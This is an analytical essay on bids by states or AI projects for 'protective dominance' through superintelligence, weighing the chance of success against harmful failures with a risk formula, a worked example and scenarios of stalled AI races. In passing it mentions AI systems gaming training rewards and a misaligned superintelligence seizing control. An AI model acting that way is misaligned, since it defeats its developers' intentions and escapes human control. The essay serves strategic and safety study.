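# Failed bids for protective dominance: how likely they are and what they leave behind

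## What a failed bid for protective dominance is

A bid for protective dominance is an attempt to make one agent (a state, company, coalition or AI system) powerful enough to protect humanity from catastrophe. The bid fails if it ends before the agent has that power. The idea comes up mainly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where some writers hope that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI could use it to end arms races and keep dangerous technology away from reckless actors. Rivals have reason to fear such a project, whatever its purpose. If they arm against it or stop cooperating because of it, and the project then stalls, the weapons and hostility remain without the protection it was meant to provide.

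### Superintelligence, alignment and decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically important activities, such as science, the economy and war. The second definition suits the question of protection better, because an AI that excelled only at mathematics would not protect anyone.

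The American government now uses the word much more loosely. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) writes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Only that older sense matters for bids, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence in this sense remains "only a theoretical possibility".

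Alignment means giving an AI system the objectives and constraints that its makers intend. Rendall and colleagues explain why this is hard. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it, and the reward is a stand-in for what they want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, and the trainer sees only the behaviour. Protection faces a further difficulty because governments will probably want AI that serves their own interests, so a superintelligence perfectly aligned with one government could still look like a weapon to all the others.

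A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI might produce such a lead because it could speed up AI research itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a rival six months behind would be five years behind at the old pace. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives reasons for doubt. Present AI systems need long training, so several projects might accelerate side by side with none far ahead. A bid could also fall short because new weapons take electricity, experiments and time, because a victim may keep a few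 nuclear missiles, or because secrets leak.

### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

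A singleton could be a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It could also be a moral code that spread everywhere because people benefited from following and enforcing it. A singleton may contain many different independent agents, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost invisible in daily life.

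The case for a protective singleton, one set up to guard humanity against catastrophe, is that it could solve coordination problems. Several powers may all prefer a world without some weapon and still build it, because none can be sure that the others will hold back. A single agency at the top could ban the weapon and enforce the ban. Bostrom puts arms races first among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races with future weapons could end in extinction, and they are costly even when no war follows. He adds a race to colonise space that would use up common resources, extreme inequality if one group seized a decisive technology for itself, and evolutionary pressures that might lead to a dystopia. Writers on AI describe more specific versions of protective dominance. In the American national project that Barnett and Scher describe, and reject as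 too dangerous, the government would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to reduce AI risks from other countries. Others imagine a pivotal act, a single large action with the first aligned AI that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI.

The first drawback Bostrom lists is that a singleton might turn out bad. A bad singleton would lack the neighbours that can overtake or invade a bad state, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever. Some kinds would also impose a heavy bureaucratic burden. Finally, creating a singleton could itself be harmful and risky, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force against strong opponents in a multipolar world, where several independent powers coexist. He adds in parentheses that trying to prevent a singleton can be harmful and risky too.

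Those two remarks raise the problem of failed bids, but Bostrom does not develop them. He does not quantify the harm a bid could cause, or distinguish bids that cause it and succeed from bids that cause it and fail. The difference is large because a successful protector might be able to dismantle the arms race that its rise set off, while after a failure nobody has that power. The parenthesis matters because much of the damage from a bid would come from the resistance to it. This also weakens any simple argument for resisting. If a bid is close to success and its maker is tolerable, fighting to stop it could do more harm than the singleton would.

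Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considered several routes, including a slow growth of public support, perhaps after a terrible war, and noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. His forecast covers all of these routes together, so it gives no separate odds for a deliberate bid.

### Four ways a bid can end

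Suppose a large state announces a programme to build an aligned superintelligence and use it to police the world's dangerous technology. If the programme succeeds, the AI works as intended, no rival can challenge it, and it shuts down secret weapons laboratories on every continent while leaving most of life alone.

A failed bid can be harmless. Suppose the programme reaches a technical limit after three years, and rival governments had never taken it very seriously. The state opens its laboratories to foreign inspectors and moves the staff to medical research. Ten years later, military budgets and treaties are much the same as they would have been without the programme.

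In another case, the programme hits the same technical ceiling, but the rivals believed everything in the announcement. During those three years they enlarged their missile forces, handed more military decisions to AI, withdrew from an inspection treaty and planted hostile code in the state's power grid. When the programme stalls, they assume the news is a trick. Nobody has died, but the next crisis will be more dangerous than it would have been without the programme. This failure is harmful, even though the engineers' results are exactly the same as in the harmless one.

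The remaining ending is immediate catastrophe. For example, a rival bombs the data centres while the programme is still running, the state retaliates, and the exchange turns nuclear. A misaligned superintelligence seizing control would also count.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible outcome of an American superintelligence project that is close to a harmful failure. The project outpaces China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of its AI, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The global balance of power hardly changes, and China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project. This is their judgement, made in support of a rival strategy of mutual deterrence, and is not based on a count of cases.

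Real failures would be harder to classify than invented ones. Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which an American national project could go wrong. War or misalignment would suggest an immediate catastrophe. A shortage of computing power, or a superintelligence that cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, would leave the project without dominance, but we could not tell from the technical facts alone whether the failure was harmless. Barnett and Scher also include a government that declines to use its superintelligence for fear of abuses of power. An authoritarian power grab could produce the wrong sort of singleton. If it became a permanent worldwide tyranny, it would count as a catastrophe, because existential risk covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

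Whether a failed bid was harmful depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Rivals arm and quarrel for many reasons, so only the additional arming and quarrelling that the bid caused counts as its harm. A failed bid could conceivably leave the world safer, if it frightened governments into signing a treaty they would otherwise have refused.

### What a harmful failure leaves behind

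The most visible damage is an arms buildup. Rivals who expect the other side to gain a decisive strategic advantage have to prepare before it does, and AI makes it hard for them to judge how much preparation is enough. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so a cautious government will assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The weapons, factories and new military doctrines remain after the bid ends, and each side can point to the other's arsenal as a reason to keep its own.

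Broken trust is less visible and may be harder to repair. A state that has tried to dominate the world, even benevolently, will struggle to convince others that it has stopped, because the same chips and data centres also serve peaceful research. Racing also encourages secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the state will have spent years hiding what it now needs to reveal. Inspection could in principle replace trust, but Hendrycks and colleagues see no adequate way to verify a treaty to halt AI development. Other states would then have to rely on the state's reputation, which its bid has damaged.

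A failed bid damages institutions abroad and at home. Barnett and Scher list breaking international norms among the drawbacks of a national project. A bidder may leave a treaty that limits it or ignore an international body that objects, and rivals may do the same. The treaty or body may not recover when the bid ends. Inside the bidding country, the project needs unusual powers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version in which the government would invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to channel AI chips into a desert compound. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A project that failed abroad might still leave behind a secretive agency and a weakened legislature.

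Entrenched hostility is a wish to see the other side weaker, and it can survive full information, whereas good evidence can change distrust, the belief that the other side will not keep its word. Sabotage is a likely source of such hostility. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use methods ranging from espionage and tampering by insiders, through cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, to strikes on data centres. Afterwards, people in one country remember that a rival tried to rule them, people in the other remember an attack on their soil, and politicians on both sides can advance their careers by appealing to these memories.

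Each kind of damage tends to make the others worse. A hostile parliament will not fund joint inspections, and without inspections each army plans for the worst.

### Why the damage counts when nobody dies

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, contrasts it with a security factor, which lowers that probability. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats conflict between great powers as a major risk factor. Doctors similarly count smoking as a risk factor, although a cigarette doesn't kill anyone on the day they smoke it.

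The damage from a failed bid likewise comes through later events that may have other causes. Suppose two powers face a 0.5 per cent chance of war each year, and the aftermath of a bid raises it to 1 per cent (both numbers are invented). Over twenty years, the chance of at least one war rises from about 9.5 per cent to about 18 per cent. A failed bid can also do damage without a war. Powers that no longer talk to each other will find it harder to contain an engineered pandemic together, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to hinder joint work on AI safety, which would make a later, unrelated AI project more dangerous.

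How much this adds to existential risk is very uncertain. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century somewhere between 0.05 and 2 per cent. That estimate leaves out the harm that hostility does by blocking cooperation against other dangers. Hostility may also reduce some risks, since frightened states invest in defences, and a vaccine stockpile built in fear of a rival works against natural diseases too. Still, an assessment of a bid that counted only success and immediate catastrophe would miss the harm done by other kinds of failure.

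### The evidence available

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody has used it to make such a bid, and no government has openly begun preparing to. In 2024, however, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A company that wants superintelligence to sell it is not trying to become humanity's guardian, although from abroad the two efforts might look alike in their early stages.

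The evidence on how such a bid would fare is therefore indirect. Scenario analysis can show how a bid might stall, but not how often it would. The theory of conflict gives reasons why rivals resist a power that promises to treat them well. There are historical attempts at dominance or invulnerability by other means, including the American atomic monopoly after 1945, missile shields and attacks on weapons programmes. There are also statistics on larger numbers of wars and would-be hegemons, but they leave out the details of each case. Today's competition between the United States and China involves the right technology, but Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers still tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and people who do not believe in a danger may react very differently once they do. War games, expert surveys and forecasts address the future bid directly, but they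 rely on what people imagine they would do.

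## How a harmful failure enters the risk calculation

A bid for protective dominance makes humanity safer only if total existential risk is lower with the bid than without it. The comparison needs seven numbers. Let h be the existential risk over a fixed period, such as a century, if nobody makes the bid. The bid succeeds with probability s and leaves a remaining risk r, since even a working protector may miss a danger or turn bad later. It fails harmlessly with probability c, and the risk stays at h. It fails harmfully with probability f, and the risk rises to h + d, where d is the later harm. With probability k the bid causes an existential catastrophe at once. The four probabilities add up to 1, and total risk with the bid is

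s·r + c·h + f·(h + d) + k

The bid lowers risk if this sum is smaller than h. Harmless failures drop out of the comparison, because the risk after them is the same as without the bid, and the rest rearranges to

s·(h − r) > f·d + k·(1 − h)

The left side is the chance of success times the risk that success removes. The right side contains the expected later harm and the harm from immediate catastrophe. The factor 1 − h excludes futures that would have ended in catastrophe anyway, since the bid makes those no worse. Because k counts at full weight, it covers only existential catastrophes. A nuclear war from which humanity recovered would need a smaller weight.

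### A worked example

The figures in this table are illustrative and are not based on evidence. The assumed existential risk without the bid is 20 per cent.

| How the bid ends | Probability | Risk afterwards | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| Harmless failure | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points |
| Harmful failure | 35% | 30% | 10.5 points |
| Immediate catastrophe | 5% | 100% | 5.0 points |
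| Total | 100% | | 21.5 points |

The bid raises risk from 20 to 21.5 per cent. An analyst who treated the harmful failures as harmless would write 20 per cent instead of 30 in the third row and get a total of 18 per cent, so the bid would appear to lower risk by two percentage points.

In the inequality, the chance of success lowers the risk by 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 points, and the chance of immediate catastrophe raises it by 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 points, for a net reduction of 2 points. With d at 10 points, harmful failures cancel that reduction when f reaches its break-even value of 20 per cent, assuming s and k stay fixed and harmless failures make up the remaining probability.

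That margin is small, and a less reliable protector would remove it. If r were 10 per cent instead of 5, success would be worth only 4 points, and the bid could break even only if no failure were harmful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, gives a reason to expect a higher r. The few people controlling a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

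### How large the later harm could be

Past bids and expert forecasts offer some evidence on s and f, but d depends on a guess about the years after the failure. The standard method calculates d from a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time among worlds that have survived so far. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses this method in an economic model of technology and survival. The probability of surviving is e raised to minus the sum of the hazard over time. Hazards from different causes add in the exponent, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each cause.

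Suppose a failed bid adds a hazard of 0.67 per cent a year for 20 years. The added hazard totals 0.134, which gives the world about an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving it and a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The world has only an 80 per cent chance of surviving everything else, so the added hazard lowers its overall chance of survival by 12.5 per cent of 80 per cent, or 10 percentage points. This is the value of d in the example.

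An extra 0.67 per cent a year is a large increase. A baseline risk of 20 per cent, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.22 per cent a year, so the failed bid would have to make existential catastrophe four times as likely as usual every year for two decades.

In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He guessed that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 points. The illustrative d is six times as large. With d at 1.7 points, the bid in the example would lower total risk to about 18.6 per cent. Even if every failure short of catastrophe were harmful, total risk would be about 18.9 per cent, still below the baseline.

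This is a serious objection to the example. Harmful failures can reverse its conclusion only if the aftermath of a bid is much more dangerous than Ord judged great-power rivalry to be. It might be, for two reasons. Ord's figure averages over futures in which the powers get along tolerably and futures in which they do not, and a harmful failure would make the worse ones more likely. The rivals would also be quarrelling over a technology that can itself cause an existential catastrophe. These reasons do not show that d should be six times Ord's figure. At f = 35 per cent, d would have to be 5.7 points to break even, which is more than three times Ord's figure.

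Ord also told 80,000 Hours that the effects of risk factors need not add up, because the factors overlap and removing one reduces the benefit of removing another. An arms buildup and broken trust both do harm partly by making war more likely, so estimating the harm from each separately and adding the results would make d too high. He was sceptical, too, of scenarios that require two unlikely disasters to coincide, since two independent events with a one-in-a-hundred chance each have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening together.

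A large d would more plausibly come from a general strain that makes the biggest risks somewhat worse. Ord suggested that the strain of climate change on governments and international institutions might raise risks such as AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. If a failed bid raised the whole 20 per cent baseline by a tenth, d would be 2 points, and the bid in the example would still reduce risk overall. The bid would increase overall risk only if failure raised the baseline by more than a quarter.

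*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a way the increase could be that large. Existential risk from AI is usually pictured as a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. The paper adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they cross critical thresholds. If such thresholds exist, the harm from a failed bid depends heavily on how weak institutions already were. The hypothesis supports counting d but does not give a value for it.

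The length of the aftermath matters as much as how dangerous each year of it is. With an extra hazard of 0.67 per cent a year, the bid in the example would break even if the aftermath lasted about eleven years instead of twenty. If a new government opened its laboratories and rebuilt relations within a decade, the bid could go from a bad gamble on average to a slightly good one.

### Failures that help or hinder cooperation

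If a failure frightens states into cooperating, d is negative. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when fear of losing control of AI would have this effect. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Whether the states race or pause depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad the states think losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely.

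When the feared harm from losing control is high enough, each state pauses out of self-interest. When the feared harm is low, both race, and they are most tempted to do so when they are nearly level. In some cases between these two, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each worries that the other will cheat. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A failed bid could move the world toward a pause or toward a race on this map. If the project nearly lost control of its AI, governments would take the danger more seriously, and a pause would become more attractive. If it hit an unexpected technical limit, they would be less sure that anyone could win, and Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty of this kind also widens the region where pausing is rational. But the stalled leader's rivals may be close behind, and the temptation to race is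 greatest when competitors are close. A state that has just tried to dominate the others would also be a poor partner in a pause that depends on trust. The failure might then remove a chance of cooperation that the world would otherwise have had, and that loss should be counted in d.

Even a small chance that a failed bid would frighten governments into a treaty can matter. In the example, harmful failures make up 35 per cent of cases. Suppose that 10 of those 35 percentage points instead ended in a treaty that cut later risk by 5 points. The remaining 25 would add 2.5 points to total risk, the treaties would subtract half a point, and, with the example's other outcomes included, the bid would leave total risk exactly where it started. Anyone who expects failed bids to have this effect needs to say how often it would happen, and why governments would not instead decide to try again with more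 money.

### What would have happened anyway

The baseline h is easy to set too low or too high. Setting it at zero would make every bid look reckless. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that many earlier studies of growth and existential risk assume that halting progress is safe, which cannot be right if dangerous technologies already exist. In their model, a permanent halt leaves the hazard constant and above zero, so a catastrophe eventually happens. A protector that could remove this hazard would be worth some risk.

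*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a trade-off between what Bostrom calls state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates as long as humanity stays vulnerable. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. According to the paper, total risk would probably stop rising after that event, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all other catastrophes.

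This account leaves out bids that stall. A project that stops short of superintelligence does not end the state risks, and if it fails harmfully, they accumulate faster. Someone still has to take the step, perhaps someone less careful and in a more hostile world. A society can therefore run the dangers of an attempt and still face the same step ten years later.

The baseline must also include bids that rivals would make even if the first state held back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, since 10 per cent is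 less than 20.

The verdict can change when we consider only the risk to humanity's survival. Suppose that a Chinese system would be as likely to escape control as an American one, and that Chinese dominance would not itself be an existential catastrophe. Holding back would then carry a 2 per cent risk (a 20 per cent chance of Chinese dominance times a 10 per cent chance of losing control). The risk of going ahead would be 10 per cent, five times as high. Someone who expects Chinese dominance to become a permanent tyranny will put the risk of holding back much closer to 20 per cent. Much of the disagreement over such a bid may be about how risky holding back is.

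A rival's bid belongs in the baseline only if the rival would make it anyway. If the rival is responding to the first bid, its bid is part of the damage the first one does. This matters because Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence but think it may feel compelled to if belief in a race takes hold. Suppose that 5 of the 20 points in the worked example came from a rival project that would exist only in response to the bid. The true baseline would be 15 per cent. The chance of success would then lower risk by 4 points and the chance of immediate catastrophe would raise it by 4.25, so the bid would increase risk overall even if none of its failures were harmful.

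### Harm from preparations

A bid, as defined here, includes its preparations, so a project that its makers abandon early counts as a failed bid. An analyst who starts the clock at the launch will miss these cases. One way to include them is to let q be the probability that preparations lead to a launch, and e the risk they add if they do not. If the other letters now describe only what happens after a launch, the expected change in risk is

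q·[f·d + k·(1 − h) − s·(h − r)] + (1 − q)·e

A better bid than the one in the table, with a 10 per cent chance of harmful failure and a 45 per cent chance of harmless failure, lowers risk by one point once launched. If only half of the preparations for such bids lead to a launch, and each abandoned one adds one point of risk, the benefit disappears. If only one in ten leads to a launch, about a tenth of a point for each abandoned one is enough to cancel the benefit. Long preparations that rarely lead to a launch could therefore do more harm than the bids themselves.

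Rivals may react to a plan well before anyone can carry it out. *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this as a game between two equally capable agents. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, the present situation is worth 0, and building the first friendly AI is worth more than seeing the other agent build it. In the post's first case, the winner can immediately control all other AI development, so the two agents run the risk of catastrophe only once. A second racer then adds no danger, so an agent who expects the other to race does better by racing too. The post's full results were not carefully checked, but this part follows directly from the payoffs. Its weak point is the assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one.

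When the danger comes from developing a technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, speed makes no direct difference to total risk, because a faster route is more dangerous each year but takes proportionally fewer years. If it is above 1, running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them in sequence. Two projects racing each other would then add to risk before either had launched a bid. The overall effect of speed remains ambiguous in their model, since faster growth can also make a society richer and more willing to pay for safety.

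Preparations could also reduce risk, making e negative. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a strong lead and then use it to negotiate an international safety regime. If rivals accepted the regime before any launch, the preparations would already have removed some of the risk that the protector was meant to remove. Rendall and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because the plan requires China not to start a preventive war as it sees the lead grow.

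### Why the probabilities move together

It is a mistake to improve a bid on paper by raising s and leaving everything else in the formula alone, and Katzke and Futerman give the main reason. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, rivals have strong grounds to attack the project before it is finished. The advantage would also require an extremely rapid jump in capability, which is when loss of control is, in theory, most likely. The military advantage that makes success valuable therefore also makes immediate catastrophe more likely.

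They allow three exceptions to the danger of war. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe they can win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and the second is unlikely because the necessary data centres would be very hard to hide. In the third, the rivals are close enough to make victory uncertain, so the danger of war falls, but so does s.

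In the worked example, when successes and immediate catastrophes replace harmless failures, each percentage point added to k, the chance of immediate catastrophe, raises total risk by 0.8 points. Each point added to s, the chance of success, lowers it by only 0.15. A stronger bid therefore reduces total risk only if s rises by more than five points for every point added to k. Raising s from 40 to 50 per cent while k rose from 5 to 8 would increase total risk from 21.5 to 22.4 per cent.

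Over part of the range, k and r could instead fall as s rises. Aschenbrenner argued for racing on the grounds that a comfortable lead would leave time to slow down and work on alignment. This is plausible if the developer has a secure lead and intends to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that intention because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment. They also expect an attack to be more likely if a rival could see the leader's AI rapidly improving itself, which is when the lead would be most valuable.

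The later harm may also depend on s. Rivals can ignore a weak bid, but one that almost succeeds shows them how close they came to losing their independence. Harmful failures may therefore be worst for the bids most likely to succeed. If so, using a single average value of d would make those bids look better than they are.

Finally, the people who estimate these numbers may be the ones who want to make the bid. Rendall and colleagues mention the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several parties can each act alone and the least cautious of them determines the outcome. Suppose ten capable groups make honest but imperfect estimates of s and k for the same kind of bid. If nine decide it is too dangerous and the tenth goes ahead, the tenth is likely to be the group that most overestimated s or underestimated k.

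## Scenario analysis: how an AI bid could stall and what it would leave

A bid for protective dominance could stall in at least six ways. AI progress may plateau, or the leader may gain a large but not decisive advantage. The leader may refuse to use the force its plan requires. Rivals may catch up, steal the technology, or sabotage the project. The project may also split internally, or halt because it finds its own AI unsafe.

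### Four claims behind a race

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay of 2025 for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers what would happen if the United States raced for a decisive strategic advantage that turned out to be unattainable. The case for racing rests on four claims, which the essay calls theses:

- **Theoretical thesis:** it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
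- **Beneficial hegemony thesis:** other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first.
- **Practical thesis:** the United States can build such AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify a major investment.
- **Race thesis:** trying to build it is the best way to make American values dominate the future, even if the attempt provokes rivals or allies.

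Advocates usually argue for the race thesis and say little about the rest. Even if the United States could build such AI and would use it well, it might still do better by not racing, because other countries would respond. An arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains power relative to the other.

Mateusz focuses on the case in which the practical thesis is false but the people who launch the project don't know it, as happens in many failed bids. The essay is about American values, not protecting humanity, so a protective bid would need to replace the second claim with the claim that the winner would lower existential risk. The practical and race theses would carry over almost unchanged.

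The main reason the essay gives for doubting the practical thesis is that nobody knows what conditions would let AI systems improve themselves rapidly, or where the improvement would stop. The longer the project takes, the more likely chance events are to determine who gets the technology first. But Mateusz points out that a system might be able to wreck civilisation even if it couldn't reliably rearrange it in one country's favour. A bid could then have almost no chance of success and still have a substantial chance of causing an immediate catastrophe.

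### Progress reaches a plateau

The essay divides the possible outcomes by whether the United States ends up with any advantage over China. In the outcomes where it has none, research may stall, or developers may turn to limited tools that make more money. Disappointment could spread to other lines of AI research and cause an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. The project would still leave useful inventions behind, and the failure would be harmless if that were all.

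In a much worse outcome on the same branch, China might answer the American project with its own, and both countries might make steady, roughly equal progress in AI, including its military uses, without either daring to strike. Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with displays of force and proxy wars that might escalate into a war more destructive than any before it. The greatest danger would be AI in control of nuclear weapons.

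As with the invented programmes described earlier, what a stalled bid leaves behind depends on whether the rival had reacted before progress stopped. In early 2025, Mateusz saw no sign that China was eager to race for dominance, but thought an American project might prompt it to start. A plateau in the first year of a quiet project might therefore do little harm, while one in the fifth year of an open race would leave two large military programmes with nothing to restrain them.

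A plateau is also hard for the competing governments to recognise. Two years without a breakthrough could mean that progress has ended or only paused, and neither government would want to be the one that stopped too soon. Rendall and colleagues expect rival states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so both might enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. Secret cyberattacks add to the risk of misjudgment, since a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised.

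One benefit of a long plateau would be that legislation, public debate and agreements between states could catch up with the technology, provided that the governments were still talking to each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) stress in *Against racing to AGI* that these processes take time and that technical progress cannot speed them up at will.

### An advantage that is large but not decisive

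In the essay's other branch, the United States wins the race but gains less than it hoped. It might be able to win a war against all the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia and India, but only with heavy losses. Or it might have the best bargaining position in the world and still have to compromise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a bid for dominance could stall even if AI keeps improving. Dominance may depend more on the gap between the leader's AI and its rival's than on how powerful the leader's AI is. If capability came in numbered levels, for example, dominating a rival at level 15 might require level 30. A leader whose rival never fell more than three or four levels behind could then keep advancing forever without becoming dominant. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that, at some level, a one-level lead would be enough.

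Mateusz supports the point with the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. In each, the United States was far stronger than its opponents and tried to change a government or secure victory for its preferred side. According to the essay, it failed abjectly each time. These cases fit the argument unevenly. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and American leaders did not invade it, partly for fear of bringing China into the war, so the contest was not simply between a strong state and a weak one. In Iraq, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and the government they overthrew never returned, but they failed to create a stable order in its place. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost power within about two months and regained it twenty years later.

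The essay's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have met outsiders with violence. Mateusz suggests that if modern states cannot impose their will there without doing morally unacceptable harm, even an enormous technological gap may not be enough. Two concessions in the essay remove most of the example's force: technological superiority does not automatically bring control, and industrial countries have little to gain from contact. Indian anthropologists peacefully handed coconuts to islanders in 1991, and India now forbids visits. A navy could quickly occupy the island, but outsiders stay away because they have little reason to go and because contact could kill the islanders.

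Still, the examples show that destroying a government or an army is much easier than running a country afterwards. A protective bid could have fairly narrow aims, since a protector that could reliably prevent the building of dangerous technology would not have to spread its values or win anyone's loyalty. Prevention would take no effort on North Sentinel, where nobody is going to build a nuclear weapon, but in a large industrial country it would mean inspecting laboratories and data centres year after year against the wishes of the people who run them. That is closer to the occupation of Iraq than to the march on Baghdad, and in China a protector would also have to deal with a nuclear arsenal, which Iraq did not have.

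A bid that stalls here could leave more damage than one that stalls on a plateau, because the weaker side has seen how far behind it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI may make it easier to find an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing them has reason to keep its forces ready to launch at short notice and to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues report a contrary view from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A weaker state that is losing ground might even automate its decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. No one would switch such a system off just because they heard that a rival's AI project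 had stalled.

### The leader will not use force

A lead in AI protects nobody unless its holder uses it. Mateusz notes that most advocates of racing advise building powerful AI first but don't say what to do next. His main exception is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed an "entente strategy" in 2024. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead by denying adversaries chips and other resources. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its opponents found it better to join. Mateusz objects that China was close behind in early 2025 and could probably stop depending on foreign suppliers eventually, so the coalition would have little time to secure its position.

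If persuasion failed within that period, the remaining options would be an attack or a large sabotage campaign. According to the essay, this would be the greatest act of aggression the United States had ever initiated, and it might start the deadliest war in history. The United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and Mateusz considers this significant evidence that it would hold back again. In that case the race would have been pointless, unless China could be counted on to give in to the threat of attack.

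The record is better evidence about open war than about covert action, which governments find easier to order and to deny. Leaders who believed that a rival's AI might end human life would also have a stronger motive to act than any president had in the 1950s. Even so, a plan can easily depend on an order that no one will give. The people who design the project are usually not the people who would have to authorise the attack, perhaps ten years later.

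A state that holds back at the last moment avoids the worst outcome but remains a threat to its rivals. They have watched it acquire the means to disarm them, and its next leader may be less scrupulous. A promise never to use those means would be hard to believe, an instance of the commitment problem. The rivals therefore have reason to keep arming, even though the present government has decided not to attack.

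Mateusz concludes that AI capable of giving a decisive advantage is probably not feasible at present, and that if it is not, an American race would have overwhelmingly undesirable consequences. Anyone who finds this plausible should probably reject the race thesis, and the two countries should instead reduce tension through transparency and verification. Katzke and Futerman recommend something similar and describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

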